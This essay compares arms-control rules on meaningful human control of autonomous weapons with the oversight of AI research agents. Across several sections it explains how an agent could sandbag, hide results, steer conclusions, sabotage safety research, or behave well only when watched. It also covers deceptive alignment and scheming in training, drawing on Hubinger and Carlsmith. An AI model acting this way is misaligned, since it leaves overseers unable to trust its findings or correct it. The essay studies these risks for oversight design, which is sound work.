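# The AI research agent as a possible adversary of its overseer

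## What are the weapons rules on human control, and what is an AI research agent?

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports research tasks over many steps with little human help. Its overseer is the person or body that assigns the research, judges it and decides what to do with the findings. Overseers often learn about the research only from the code the agent wrote, the results it kept and the summary it handed in. This works well enough if the agent only makes honest mistakes, but much less well if it might deliberately underperform, leave out results or slant its conclusions.

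Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have worked for more than a decade on what it takes for a person to control a weapon that picks its own targets. They call the standard meaningful human control, which requires that people control the use of force in substance and not only by pressing a button. This standard is a natural model for overseeing AI research, but the people who developed it were thinking of machines that break, not machines that mislead their users.

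### Weapons that choose their targets

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A person still switches it on, and usually someone has decided where it will operate and what kind of target it should attack, but no one picks the particular object it strikes. Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises the development and use of weapons, gives the example of a machine programmed to apply force to heat patterns common to armoured vehicles.

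States have argued for years about where the category ends, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* of 18 December 2025, a working draft from the treaty's expert group, covered any combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A system still fell in the category if a human had only set the target parameters. On the last evening of the group's talks, in September 2026, its chair put on record how delegations should read the later wording. According to a United Nations transcript of that session, a system is classified by what it can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. A weapon stays in the category if the attackers name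 only a class of targets and the system determines which members of the class to hit. This does not apply when the attackers have picked out a particular formation themselves.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36 coined the phrase in the longer form "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The organisation was writing on the subject by 2013. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a later attempt to turn the idea into a working framework, cites two Article 36 papers from that year, including a memorandum for CCW delegates meeting in November.

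The fullest early statement is Heather Roff and Richard Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, an April 2016 briefing paper for delegates. It starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense.

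Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 more or less agreed, but replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody spelled out the control people need. States still have to define that control.

The phrase "over individual attacks" matters too, because the laws of war address human beings. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for instance, places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and those people must judge each attack in the circumstances of the moment. The organisation Article 36 concludes that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgment each time. The organisation worries that autonomy will broaden the meaning of "attack" until one approval covers a whole campaign.

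### The four elements

Roff and Moyes offer four elements that make up human control.

The first concerns the technology, which should be predictable, reliable and transparent. As Article 36 explains it, a predictable system responds in ways one can expect. A reliable system is not prone to failure, and when it does fail, it doesn't cause the outcomes one most wants to avoid. A transparent system is one that the people using it in practice can understand. Roff and Moyes ask for somewhat more transparency, saying that a user should be able to interrogate the system about the decisions, goals, subgoals or reasoning behind its actions. Predictability also depends on the surroundings. Article 36 argues that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer time of independent operation always mean less control, because people and objects move about and the commander's intentions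 may change.

The second element is accurate information for the user. A commander needs to know the outcome sought (including the outcomes to avoid), the technology, and the context of use. In practice, this means knowing which objects the weapon will treat as targets, how large an area its warhead will affect, and whether civilians are nearby. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists three ways people fall short of this: they may not understand the system, they may trust it too much (automation bias), or they may know too little about the environment where it is operating.

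The third is timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention. A person has to start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still good, and there should be some way to stop it afterwards. Roff and Moyes allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and for very fast systems they allow another system or process to intervene instead of a person.

The last element is accountability to a certain standard. It places responsibility on human beings after the event, and people who expect to answer for their actions also tend to take more care beforehand. It applies to the commander, to those who build and maintain the weapon, and to those who supply the information. Roff has suggested treating advanced autonomous weapons, for the near term, like the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A commander can be at fault for failing to train and look after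 such an animal properly.

All four are matters of degree. Roff and Moyes speak of "sufficient" predictability and "sufficient" confidence in the information, for example, and they accept that states will decide politically what counts as sufficient.

### What states have agreed

None of the four elements is treaty law in its own right, and the closest thing to an official version is recent and thinner than the 2016 paper. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. It adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. (Some accounts give 5 September. The chair had stopped the clock that evening so that delegates could finish, and they went on into the early hours.)

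The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result a week later, according to the United Nations transcript of preparations for the Seventh Review Conference. The agreed elements characterise lethal autonomous weapons and affirm that the laws of war apply to them. They require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. They also contain measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risk, which are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

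Most of Roff and Moyes's first element is missing from that summary, though it had been in the draft. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), described the July version as requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC called the requirements for testing and for adequate predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removes all references to these four properties, as well as references to design and development and to ethical considerations. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

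The cut seems to have come very late. On 3 September, Armenia's delegate was still welcoming "safeguards concerning reliability and bias" in that morning's draft, according to the United Nations' transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria later complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Anyone quoting the rules should therefore check which version they are using. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, publishes the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, alongside the superseded drafts of December, June, July and 3 September.

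In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The word "control" stayed in the September text, but Türkiye joined the consensus on the stated understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use.

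The CCW's member states held their Review Conference in November. The CCW works by consensus, and the legal news service Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Around 100 countries backed the move, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it.

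So "the weapons rules" combine old and binding law on attacks, a consensus text with no legal force of its own, and proposals that go further than either. The proposals are the most useful for a comparison with AI research because they describe what control consists of.

### What a research agent does, and what its overseer decides

In a typical job, a researcher describes a task, such as finding out whether a change to a training method makes a model better at mathematics. The agent reads the existing code, decides which experiments to run, writes the software for them and starts them. It watches for crashes, analyses the results and writes up what it found. The researcher may check the work along the way or read only the write-up.

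An agent can fail at any of these steps without meaning to. Its software may contain a bug, or the experiment may be too small to show a real effect. The overseer can therefore learn very little about why a task failed from the failure alone.

The overseer still decides which question to ask, how much computing power and access to grant, whether to believe the result, whether to have somebody repeat it, and whether to act on it. Acting on it may mean publishing a paper, changing how the company trains its next model, or concluding that a safety measure works and dropping the alternative.

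### Four ways to mislead an overseer

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability while appearing to try. For example, a teenager who never wants to wash the dishes again might wash them badly while pretending to make an effort, so that the family stops asking.

Hiding results means leaving out findings so that the overseer believes they do not exist. For example, someone selling a house might commission a roof survey and a damp survey, then show the buyer only the roof survey.

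Steering conclusions means choosing questions, methods or emphasis so that the overseer reaches the agent's preferred conclusion. It may involve no false statements. For example, a family member who wants to go to the seaside might offer to compare hotels and then rank them by distance from the beach, using only correct figures.

An agent commits research sabotage if it does any of these things in order to make research fail or reach a wrong result. The purpose matters because every summary leaves something out, and a careless choice of method can look much like sabotage.

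Scheming, a broader pattern that might explain such acts, means pursuing aims the overseer would reject while hiding them to keep the chance to act on them. A sales manager who plans to leave and take the clients along may work impeccably for a year to earn access to the client list, and during that year the manager's record looks the same as a loyal colleague's.

A system capable of these behaviours is strategic, meaning that it chooses what to do partly to influence what the overseer believes or does. Being strategic in this sense does not require consciousness. A non-strategic system, such as a thermostat or a landmine, behaves the same way regardless of what anyone will see, believe or do in response.

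### Why borrow from the weapons debate

Roff and Moyes's second premise applies to AI research agents almost unchanged. An overseer who approves a finding because the agent's summary recommends it, without really understanding what the agent did, is in much the same position as an operator who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it. Both processes include a human, but that does little to establish human control.

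Roff and Moyes also present their elements first as conditions for human control over technology in general, and only then apply them to the use of force. Their "machine" explicitly includes software systems and artificial agents. People already apply ideas about civilian AI to weapons. At a side event during the September talks, speakers compared the EU's and South Korea's AI laws to see what weapons negotiators might learn from them about human judgment and control. Applying the four elements to AI research is still an analogy that needs testing. A first version might look like this.

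| Element | What a commander needs to know | What a research overseer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable, transparent technology | Will the weapon respond as expected here, and fail safely if it fails? | Will the agent do the task as expected, and can anyone find out why it made its choices? |
| Accurate information | What is the objective, what will the weapon take for a target, and who else is there? | What was the question, what did the agent actually run, and what did it find? |
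| Timely action and intervention | Is the picture still current, and can someone stop the weapon? | Can someone stop or redirect the work before others build on it? |
| Accountability | Who answers for the strike? | Who answers for a decision that rests on a wrong finding? |

The weapons rules only partly fit AI research agents. The laws of war require a human to exercise judgment over each attack, but research has no agreed equivalent unit. An overseer might approve each experiment, each finished task or a month's programme of work, so the unit could be stretched, as Article 36 fears could happen with attacks, without anyone breaking a rule. The harm also differs, because a wrong finding usually does nothing until somebody relies on it, which leaves more time to catch it but also more time for it to spread.

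The two cases differ most in the information row. A commander can learn about the target area from scouts, satellites and other units, and about the weapon from engineers who tested it. The research overseer may get the answers to all three questions in that row from the agent.

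## What do the weapons rules assume about the system they control?

The people who write weapons rules have thought hard about deception by the enemy. Roff and Moyes's 2016 briefing paper, the US military's directive on autonomous weapons and the clauses that diplomats negotiated in Geneva all deal with weapons that malfunction, surprise their operators or are hacked, but none deals with a weapon that hides something from its own side.

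### Roff and Moyes: a tool that breaks

Roff and Moyes describe technology as "a tool for translating user intent into outcomes in a particular context". In this description, only the user has intent. The tool may carry it out well or badly, and they are certain that every tool will eventually break. They therefore ask for graceful degradation, meaning that a damaged system should lose its abilities safely rather than fail catastrophically. For example, when a lift's cable snaps, its brakes grip the rails. Roff and Moyes connect this advice with "exogenous events or shocks", which come from outside the system.

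The phrase "intentional or unintentional malfunctions" fits less neatly. They write that designers should plan for safety after such malfunctions, but they don't explain who would intend one. They seem most likely to mean sabotage by a person, since they never discuss a machine with intentions of its own.

Roff and Moyes's idea of transparency also depends on the system's honesty, because users check that the system keeps to its goals by questioning the system itself. If the user's goal changes, the system has to adopt the new one, with "transparent functions providing assurance that this alignment occurred". This is fine for a missile that displays its new target coordinates, but if a system had some reason to misreport its goals, users couldn't trust the display either. Roff and Moyes list several things that affect people's confidence in information, including how reliable the source has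 been and whether anyone can verify what it supplies. Verification would help against a deceptive system, but a good record would help much less, because the system could report accurately until it had a reason to deceive.

The word "tool" is deliberate. If people view autonomous weapons "as tools, and not as agents", existing law on commanders can apply to them, whereas treating a weapon as a moral or legal agent makes it less clear who is responsible for it. This is a sensible argument about responsibility, but it doesn't show that a weapon can't behave strategically, since a system could mislead its operator without being a moral agent.

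The laws of war already have a doctrine for soldiers who may misbehave and lie about it. Under command responsibility, a commander is responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under her effective control. Roff's comparison with mine-hunting marine mammals partly captures this problem, since an animal has its own inclinations, but nobody expects a dolphin to hide a mine from its handler.

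### The US directive: failure without a motive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets binding policy for the American military. One of its aims is to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target.

The glossary defines failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. It then lists possible causes. Sorted by where the trouble starts, they look like this:

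| Where the trouble starts | Causes on the list |
|---|---|
| People on the weapon's own side | Human error; faulty human-machine interaction; software coding errors |
| Equipment | Malfunctions; degraded communications |
| The enemy | Cyber-attacks or infiltration of the supply chain; jamming; spoofing; decoys; other countermeasures |
| Surroundings | Unanticipated situations on the battlefield |

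None of the listed causes is a purpose of the weapon's own. The Department introduces the list with "including, but not limited to", so a lawyer could add such a cause without amending anything. But the rest of the definition would fit it awkwardly. A system that sandbags can perform as intended but doesn't, which is hardly an "inability". And a system that does its assigned task well while concealing a further ability has lost no functionality.

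Nearly half of the list concerns the enemy, including ways the enemy might deceive the weapon, such as spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and decoys (fake targets).

The Department requires weapons to function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary sees how a weapon behaves and changes tactics in response, so testers have to plan for an opponent who is trying to defeat it. If the expected countermeasures change so much that a modified weapon's earlier approval no longer covers it, senior officials must generally review it again.

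For tests of the weapon's own behaviour, the Department describes a weapon as having a number of operating states, with a "state transition matrix" that characterises how it can move from one to another. When a software change creates a new state, testers may have to run further trials to find out how the weapon behaves in it. This works if a weapon in a given state behaves the same way on the test range and in the field. The Department also requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could in principle include a learned tendency to conceal things, but they can only analyse behaviour they observe.

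Some of the safeguards rely on the weapon to carry them out. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the engagement or request more input from the operator. To do this, it has to detect that it is outside those limits and respond. The Department's ethical principles also call for the ability to switch off "deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", but an operator can do this only after noticing the behaviour.

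The Department's directive would not cover an AI research agent. It excludes systems that are not weapons, as well as autonomous cyberspace capabilities, which are probably the military systems most similar to such an agent.

### The UN clauses: understanding through testing

Some of the most relevant UN language survives only in drafts, such as the *Rolling text* (2025) (the December draft) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

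Under that draft, states should make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, its limitations and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. To do this, states should test and evaluate the weapon, including through realistic simulations, and train and instruct commanders and operators. The tests are supposed to produce knowledge of the weapon, and the training is supposed to pass it on to operators.

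The July 2026 version went further. According to the ICRC, it required testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". Varying the environment is a good way to find faults that depend on heat, dust or crowded streets. Testers can change the weather, terrain and target fairly easily, but changing whether the weapon is under test is much harder.

In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair's September summary of the adopted text mentions understanding a weapon's use and effects but not its capabilities. The summary may omit capabilities only because it is short.

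Capability matters elsewhere in the adopted text because it determines which weapons the text covers, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out. Someone therefore has to find out what each weapon can do. If a system could hide an ability during its tests, officials might misclassify it from the start.

The clause on mission parameters comes closest to treating the system itself as a source of trouble. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep a stricter-sounding version, with assurances that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. Hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the corresponding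 paragraph to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human has already authorised (United Nations transcript).

These rules all concern changes that the weapon makes after people have set its parameters. An AI system that acquired an unwanted aim in training and kept it would have made no such change, just as a delivery driver who took the job to steal parcels might follow the assigned route perfectly.

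### Three assumptions

The wording of these texts relies on three assumptions, which are worth separating because a system can break one and keep the others.

**Faults do not depend on being watched.** Worn brakes are just as worn at the inspection garage as on the motorway, so a driver can learn something from an inspection about how the car will brake on the motorway. A test is much less informative if the system behaves differently during it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had used software in its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. The software detected the tests and ran the full pollution controls only then, so the cars passed, but the results revealed very little about their emissions on the road.

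**The system does not shape the operator's information in order to mislead.** A fuel gauge can stick at "full" and leave a driver without petrol, but it doesn't stick in order to stop the driver from refuelling. Its errors don't depend on how the driver would respond to the truth, so the driver can catch them by tracking the mileage, and a gauge that has worked for years deserves some trust.

**The rules assume that the opponent is outside the system.** Anti-tamper devices and cybersecurity keep unauthorised people from getting into a weapon and changing what it does. They can do this well and still give no protection if the system itself is the opponent, just as a good front-door lock doesn't stop a lodger from stealing.

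A hacked weapon might feed its operator false information, which violates the second assumption, but the opponent is still an outsider using the weapon. An AI assistant might exaggerate the success of an experiment because users have rewarded good news. That also distorts the overseer's information, though the assistant isn't opposing anyone. A scheming research agent would violate all three assumptions.

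### Nature does not bluff

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the underlying distinction in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) using two devils from theology. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who wants to win and will use any trick or disguise. The Augustinian devil is disorder and the limits of human knowledge. It can be very hard to overcome, but it has no plan and doesn't change once people have worked out how it behaves. Wiener thought that scientists face the Augustinian kind, because nature can be hard to understand but doesn't try to deceive them.

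He concluded from this that a physicist can take years over a problem and make plenty of mistakes, because nature doesn't change its behaviour to defeat the physicist's methods. The physicist's success therefore depends on their best moments, while a chess player's depends more on their worst, because an alert opponent will punish a single blunder.

Most people who oversee AI research were trained like the physicist. They expect the cause of a puzzling result to still be there tomorrow, and they relax when a routine experiment gives the expected answer. With a strategic agent they would need the chess player's habits, especially during routine work, when they are least likely to check.

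Engineers make a similar distinction between reliability and security. A reliability engineer estimates how often parts fail and adds spares. If each of two sensors fails on one flight in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both will fail together on about one flight in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000). A security engineer can't multiply like this, because an attacker who has learned to fool one sensor can probably fool an identical one with the same trick, and will choose when to do it. Ross Anderson and Roger Needham draw this contrast in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). Most engineers deal with Murphy's law, under which things go wrong by bad luck, but designers of security protocols have to assume that Satan is running the machine and will produce subtly wrong answers at the worst possible time.

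The Department of Defense uses both safety and security engineering, citing a military standard for system safety alongside its requirements for cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms. It applies security to enemies and other unauthorised parties, but treats the weapon's own behaviour as a matter of reliability, or in Wiener's terms, as part of nature.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), building on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. In that theory, people have the kind of control that matters for praise and blame when the process that produces their actions responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this idea to machines with two conditions.

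The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. For example, if a commander's reasons include sparing civilians, a weapon that tracks those reasons will hold its fire when a school bus drives into the target area. Nobody needs to be at the controls at that moment, as long as the weapon responds appropriately to those reasons.

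The tracing condition requires that people can trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

Ordinary weapons can fail to track human reasons too. Miller (2025), a philosopher, argues that machines can't respond to moral reasons as such and can only follow substitutes that programmers choose. One of his examples is a rule to shoot only at armed, two-legged figures in light blue uniforms who are not close to other two-legged figures. A weapon following this rule might well shoot a soldier who was trying to surrender with a rifle still slung over one shoulder. That would be a terrible failure, but testers could observe it by staging the scene on a range.

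Scheming produces a failure that testers may not see. Let *r* stand for the overseer's reasons and *w* for whether the system believes someone is watching. Tracking requires that behaviour depend on *r* in the right way regardless of *w*, so that

behaviour = *f*(*r*).

A schemer behaves differently:

behaviour = *f*(*r*) if it believes someone is watching, and *g* if it does not,

where *g* serves the schemer's own aims. Unless the system misjudges when it is under observation, every case the overseer sees comes from the *f*(*r*) part. The overseer could change the instructions a hundred times, see the agent adjust correctly each time, and reasonably conclude that it tracks the overseer's reasons. In a way the agent does respond to them, but only as facts about what the overseer wants to see.

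Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition still works for a scheming system, because such a system fails the tracking condition. The difficulty is telling whether a system meets that condition. Good behaviour across many varied tests is a fair sign that an ordinary weapon does, but we would also expect it from a system that was scheming and so failed the condition.

Tracing is harder when an agent hides what it can do. Suppose an overseer tests whether an agent can find security holes in software. The agent fails on purpose, so the overseer gives it access to the company's servers. Nobody in the chain understands what the agent can do, even though somebody ran the right test and read the result correctly.

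People may still be responsible for a system they don't understand. Miller argues that officials who deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that its effects are unpredictable are morally responsible for the resulting harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. By the same reasoning, an overseer who knows that agents can sandbag couldn't simply plead ignorance. But that overseer would be responsible for taking a known risk, while the tracing condition requires a person who understands the system.

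### What the weapons rules do cover

Not all of this is an oversight. The rules cover hacking, and the Department of Defense also lists enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain, which could put a hostile design inside a weapon before the military receives it. The rules cover learning systems through the clause on mission parameters and the American requirements to analyse emergent behaviour and to show that a weapon can be reprogrammed quickly. They also cover overtrust. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should prevent automation bias as much as possible, and in a United Nations transcript one delegation values the provisions on "unintentional bias and the automation bias".

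The assumption was also reasonable for the weapons in question. A munition that compares heat patterns with a target profile does not represent its commander's beliefs and has nothing to gain from changing them. Miller says more generally that technology has no purpose apart from its actual or potential users. All three assumptions hold well for a machine like this, and testers would use their time better checking its sensors than worrying about its loyalty.

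Miller's argument still allows for scheming. He doubts that AI systems can pursue something for its own sake, as a person pursues happiness, but he accepts that they can aim at a goal, which is all that scheming requires. Whether a system aims at something its makers did not choose depends on how they trained it.

The existing safeguards would also do less against a scheming system than they might seem to. Security staff looking for hackers would find no intruder. Miller mentions stopping a weapon from learning during a mission as a way to keep its unpredictability low, but this would preserve whatever aims it already had. The usual advice against automation bias is to examine the machine's output more critically, which helps only if the person has something independent to compare it with.

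The assumption that the opponent is outside the system may be getting weaker for weapons as well. Writing for EJIL: Talk!, the legal scholar Aurel Sari describes networks in which a sensor collects data, an analytical engine processes it and a weapon acts on the output. The component doing each job can change with the circumstances. Sari argues that, under the adopted wording, people can't always tell in advance which combination counts as the weapon. If the analytical engine were a strategic system, the operator could no longer assume that the opponent was outside the weapon, and might not know which components were part of it.

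## Why might a research agent have a stake in deceiving its overseer?

A system has a reason to deceive people only if it can gain something by doing so. Developers don't set out to give research agents such a reason, so it would have to come from training.

Developers train a modern AI model largely by having a person or a program score its attempts at tasks. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes down the model's aims during this process, and quite different aims can earn the same score. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with no other way to turn it on. If developers reward a model whenever the lamp comes on, a model that aims for light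 and a model that aims for button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so the developers can't tell from the scores which one they have.

### Learning to look successful

Graders reward work that they think is good, and they are sometimes wrong. Suppose an agent runs an experiment eight times, gets the hoped-for result twice, and writes up only the two successes. If the grader gives the write-up a high score, training makes that kind of write-up more likely next time. The agent needn't have any view about the grader at this stage. Pupils learn to pad their essays in much the same way, without deciding to fool the teacher.

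A capable model may also work out how people score it and start aiming for a high score. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, calls this playing "the training game". Joe Carlsmith compares such a model to an engineer who tries to get good performance reviews, while a colleague tries to make good widgets. The two engineers usually make the same widgets, but the first will make a bad one if it would pass the review.

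A model can score worse for being honest, even on questions about itself. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) borrows an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper in which someone asks a model whether it wants to help humans. A cheerful "yes" will probably score better than a long answer about how the model's wants may not resemble human ones, even if the long answer is truer.

A research agent won't necessarily have a stake in deceiving its overseer. Rewarding an action makes the model more likely to repeat it, but as Carlsmith notes, that leaves open what the model ends up wanting, if it wants anything.

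A reward-seeker, meaning a model that values the score for its own sake, has a stake in what the overseer thinks of its work on the current task. This problem is fairly manageable when the overseer can check the result. In one of Carlsmith's examples, people ask a model to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. Anyone can see whether the banana is there, so a reward-seeker has no reason to hold back. The problem grows with the length of the task, because a model that expects its score in a year might gain from a six-month plot that would be useless to a model expecting its score the same day.

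### Playing along to protect an aim

An aim that outlasts the task gives a model a much bigger stake. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as many times as possible. The robot will make five runs, and the first two are for training. If it goes to B in either training run, the algorithm permanently changes its aim to A. Nobody changes the robot during the last three runs.

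If the robot goes to B during training, it gets there once and then loses its aim. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its aim and can reach B in all three remaining runs. So a robot that understands the set-up will behave perfectly throughout training.

The example assumes that the robot knows all these facts. If it thought the three free runs would happen with probability *p*, it would expect 3*p* visits to B from waiting and one visit from going there immediately. Waiting would get it more visits on average only if *p* was above one third.

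Hubinger and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive alignment, and they think it requires three things:

- The model has an aim that extends past the next adjustment to its weights. Without one, it has no reason to care what the adjustment does.
- It understands that people are selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. Otherwise it sees no reason to give up anything now.
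- It expects the threat of modification to end, because training will stop or because it can find a way out. If the threat is permanent, there is nothing to wait for.

The threat can also be that people will shut the model down or never deploy it.

The lasting aim is the least certain of these requirements. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear when training would encourage one. They think it is most likely to when the task calls for a lasting aim, such as when the model's actions have permanent consequences. Companies have obvious reasons to want agents that can handle such tasks. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that tries to make as much money as possible for its company over the next year, and a long research programme would call for a similarly lasting aim.

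Carlsmith's main argument for taking scheming seriously is that many different aims would lead to it. A model that wanted to maximize the number of paperclips over all time would have a reason to fake good behavior in training, and so would one that wanted to maximize staples or happiness. An honest model that scores equally well needs an aim much closer to what the developers reward, so far fewer aims would produce one.

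He is cautious about what to conclude from this. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is weak evidence of where Bob eats, because he may prefer Mexican food. Training might likewise favour honest models, however few there are.

Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that a model would perform well in training in substantial part to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The estimate is for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation, and whose developers used standard methods to train it on long, varied, real-world tasks. He says he pulled the number from his gut.

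### Carlsmith's reasons for doubt

A model that behaves well in training to protect its aim may not succeed, because training continues to change the model and may alter what it wants as well as what it can do. Carlsmith compares this to a worker who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for a favourite charity, while a machine constantly rewires the worker's brain to improve the stacking. The worker might well come to prefer different charities, or become obsessed with bricks.

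Carlsmith and Hubinger's group also draw nearly opposite conclusions from the fact that a schemer's hidden aim no longer affects its behaviour once it cooperates fully. Hubinger's group concludes that training will leave the aim unchanged, apart from some random drift. Carlsmith, following an objection by Katja Grace, replies that nothing then prevents the aim from changing. If wanting paperclips and wanting staples produce identical behaviour, a model could drift from one to the other, and a model that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme.

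The reward for scheming may also be a long way off. A model too weak to escape human control would have to influence its successor, which might have to influence a third model before one was strong enough to escape. Carlsmith thinks this is a real obstacle, but it would matter less if successive models had similar aims anyway, or if they cooperated.

Scheming also takes extra reasoning. Carlsmith makes a rough calculation for a model that can take up to 10,000 sequential reasoning steps before it responds. If it uses ten of them to work out that it should play along, it loses 0.1% of its reasoning. The possible benefit is a simpler goal, which he estimates frees at most 0.0001% of the model's capacity. The loss is a thousand times larger than the benefit, so training might favour models that don't scheme. He warns that this may not apply to models with some form of memory, which wouldn't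 have to repeat the reasoning each time. Research agents usually keep notes and write out long chains of reasoning, so the loss for them could be very small.

If training does work against schemers, their greater number may not matter much. Suppose there were 2<sup>100</sup> scheming aims for every honest one. A hundred training updates could offset this if each ruled out half of the remaining scheming aims. But a schemer that behaves perfectly in training gives the algorithm very little to penalise. The pressure against scheming would have to come from any performance a model loses by scheming, or from early training, when a model with a long-term aim doesn't yet know that it should hide it.

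Carlsmith sees reasons both to expect scheming and to doubt it. Aims that would lead a model to scheme seem alarmingly common among the aims it could have. Yet the claim that any real model scores well because it wants power later is a very specific one.

### Why research raises the stakes

An agent that does AI research learns about its own situation as part of the job. Hubinger and colleagues worried in 2019 that a model forecasting technology shares might read about current AI and work out what it was. A research agent may edit the training code for the next model, read papers on how developers catch deceptive systems, and design the tests developers use. Models already tell tests from real use more often than they used to, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

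The findings can also affect the agent. Suppose a company asks an agent whether a new monitoring method catches models that hide things. If the agent says yes, the company may use the method on this agent and its successors. A schemer would therefore have a reason to make a good method look useless. A firm's accountant has a similar conflict of interest when asked whether the firm needs an outside auditor. Most accountants would answer honestly, but a sensible owner would still take the conflict into account.

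Carlsmith calls such behaviour "early undermining", in which an AI still under human control works against people's efforts to align, control and secure later systems. He distinguishes safety research designed to look good from safety research designed to fail in ways that help an AI takeover. A weak supervisor may miss both, but the second is much worse, just as software that secretly embezzles from a company is much worse than buggy software that impresses a boss who can't code.

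| | Reward-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | A high score on this task | Something beyond the task, which it can pursue later if people trust it |
| Work the overseer can check | Does it well | Usually does it well, but may hold back where its aim is at stake |
| Work the overseer can't check | Makes it look good | Makes it look good, and may make it wrong in a useful direction |
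| A genuine offer of reward for bad behaviour | Takes it, and so reveals itself | May refuse, because continued trust is worth more |

The subject of the research matters more to a schemer than to a reward-seeker. In a study of battery chemistry, a schemer probably doesn't care which electrolyte performs best, and may do excellent work to earn trust. A reward-seeker would have the same reason to exaggerate a result about batteries as one about AI safety.

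There are also reasons to expect less sabotage than this suggests. If people caught a schemer, they could study it and warn others, so fear of getting caught may keep it honest for a long time. Carlsmith points out that a very cautious schemer might contribute so much to safety research while it waited that its opportunity never came. He also thinks much useful safety research may not require models with long-term aims. It may consist of fairly simple experiments that people can check, and developers could train models for it on short tasks.

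### Could a weapon have a stake?

A missile's guidance system has no stake in deceiving its overseer. It has no goal that extends past the flight and no representation of having been selected, so it meets none of Hubinger's conditions.

A weapon run by a general-purpose model could be different. Suppose a military put the kind of model that runs research projects in charge of a group of drones. The model would keep whatever habits and aims it had picked up in training. *AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), concludes that deception extends from language models to embodied systems, the category that includes robots. That doesn't establish that any weapon in service behaves this way, but the theory doesn't assume that the model does peaceful work.

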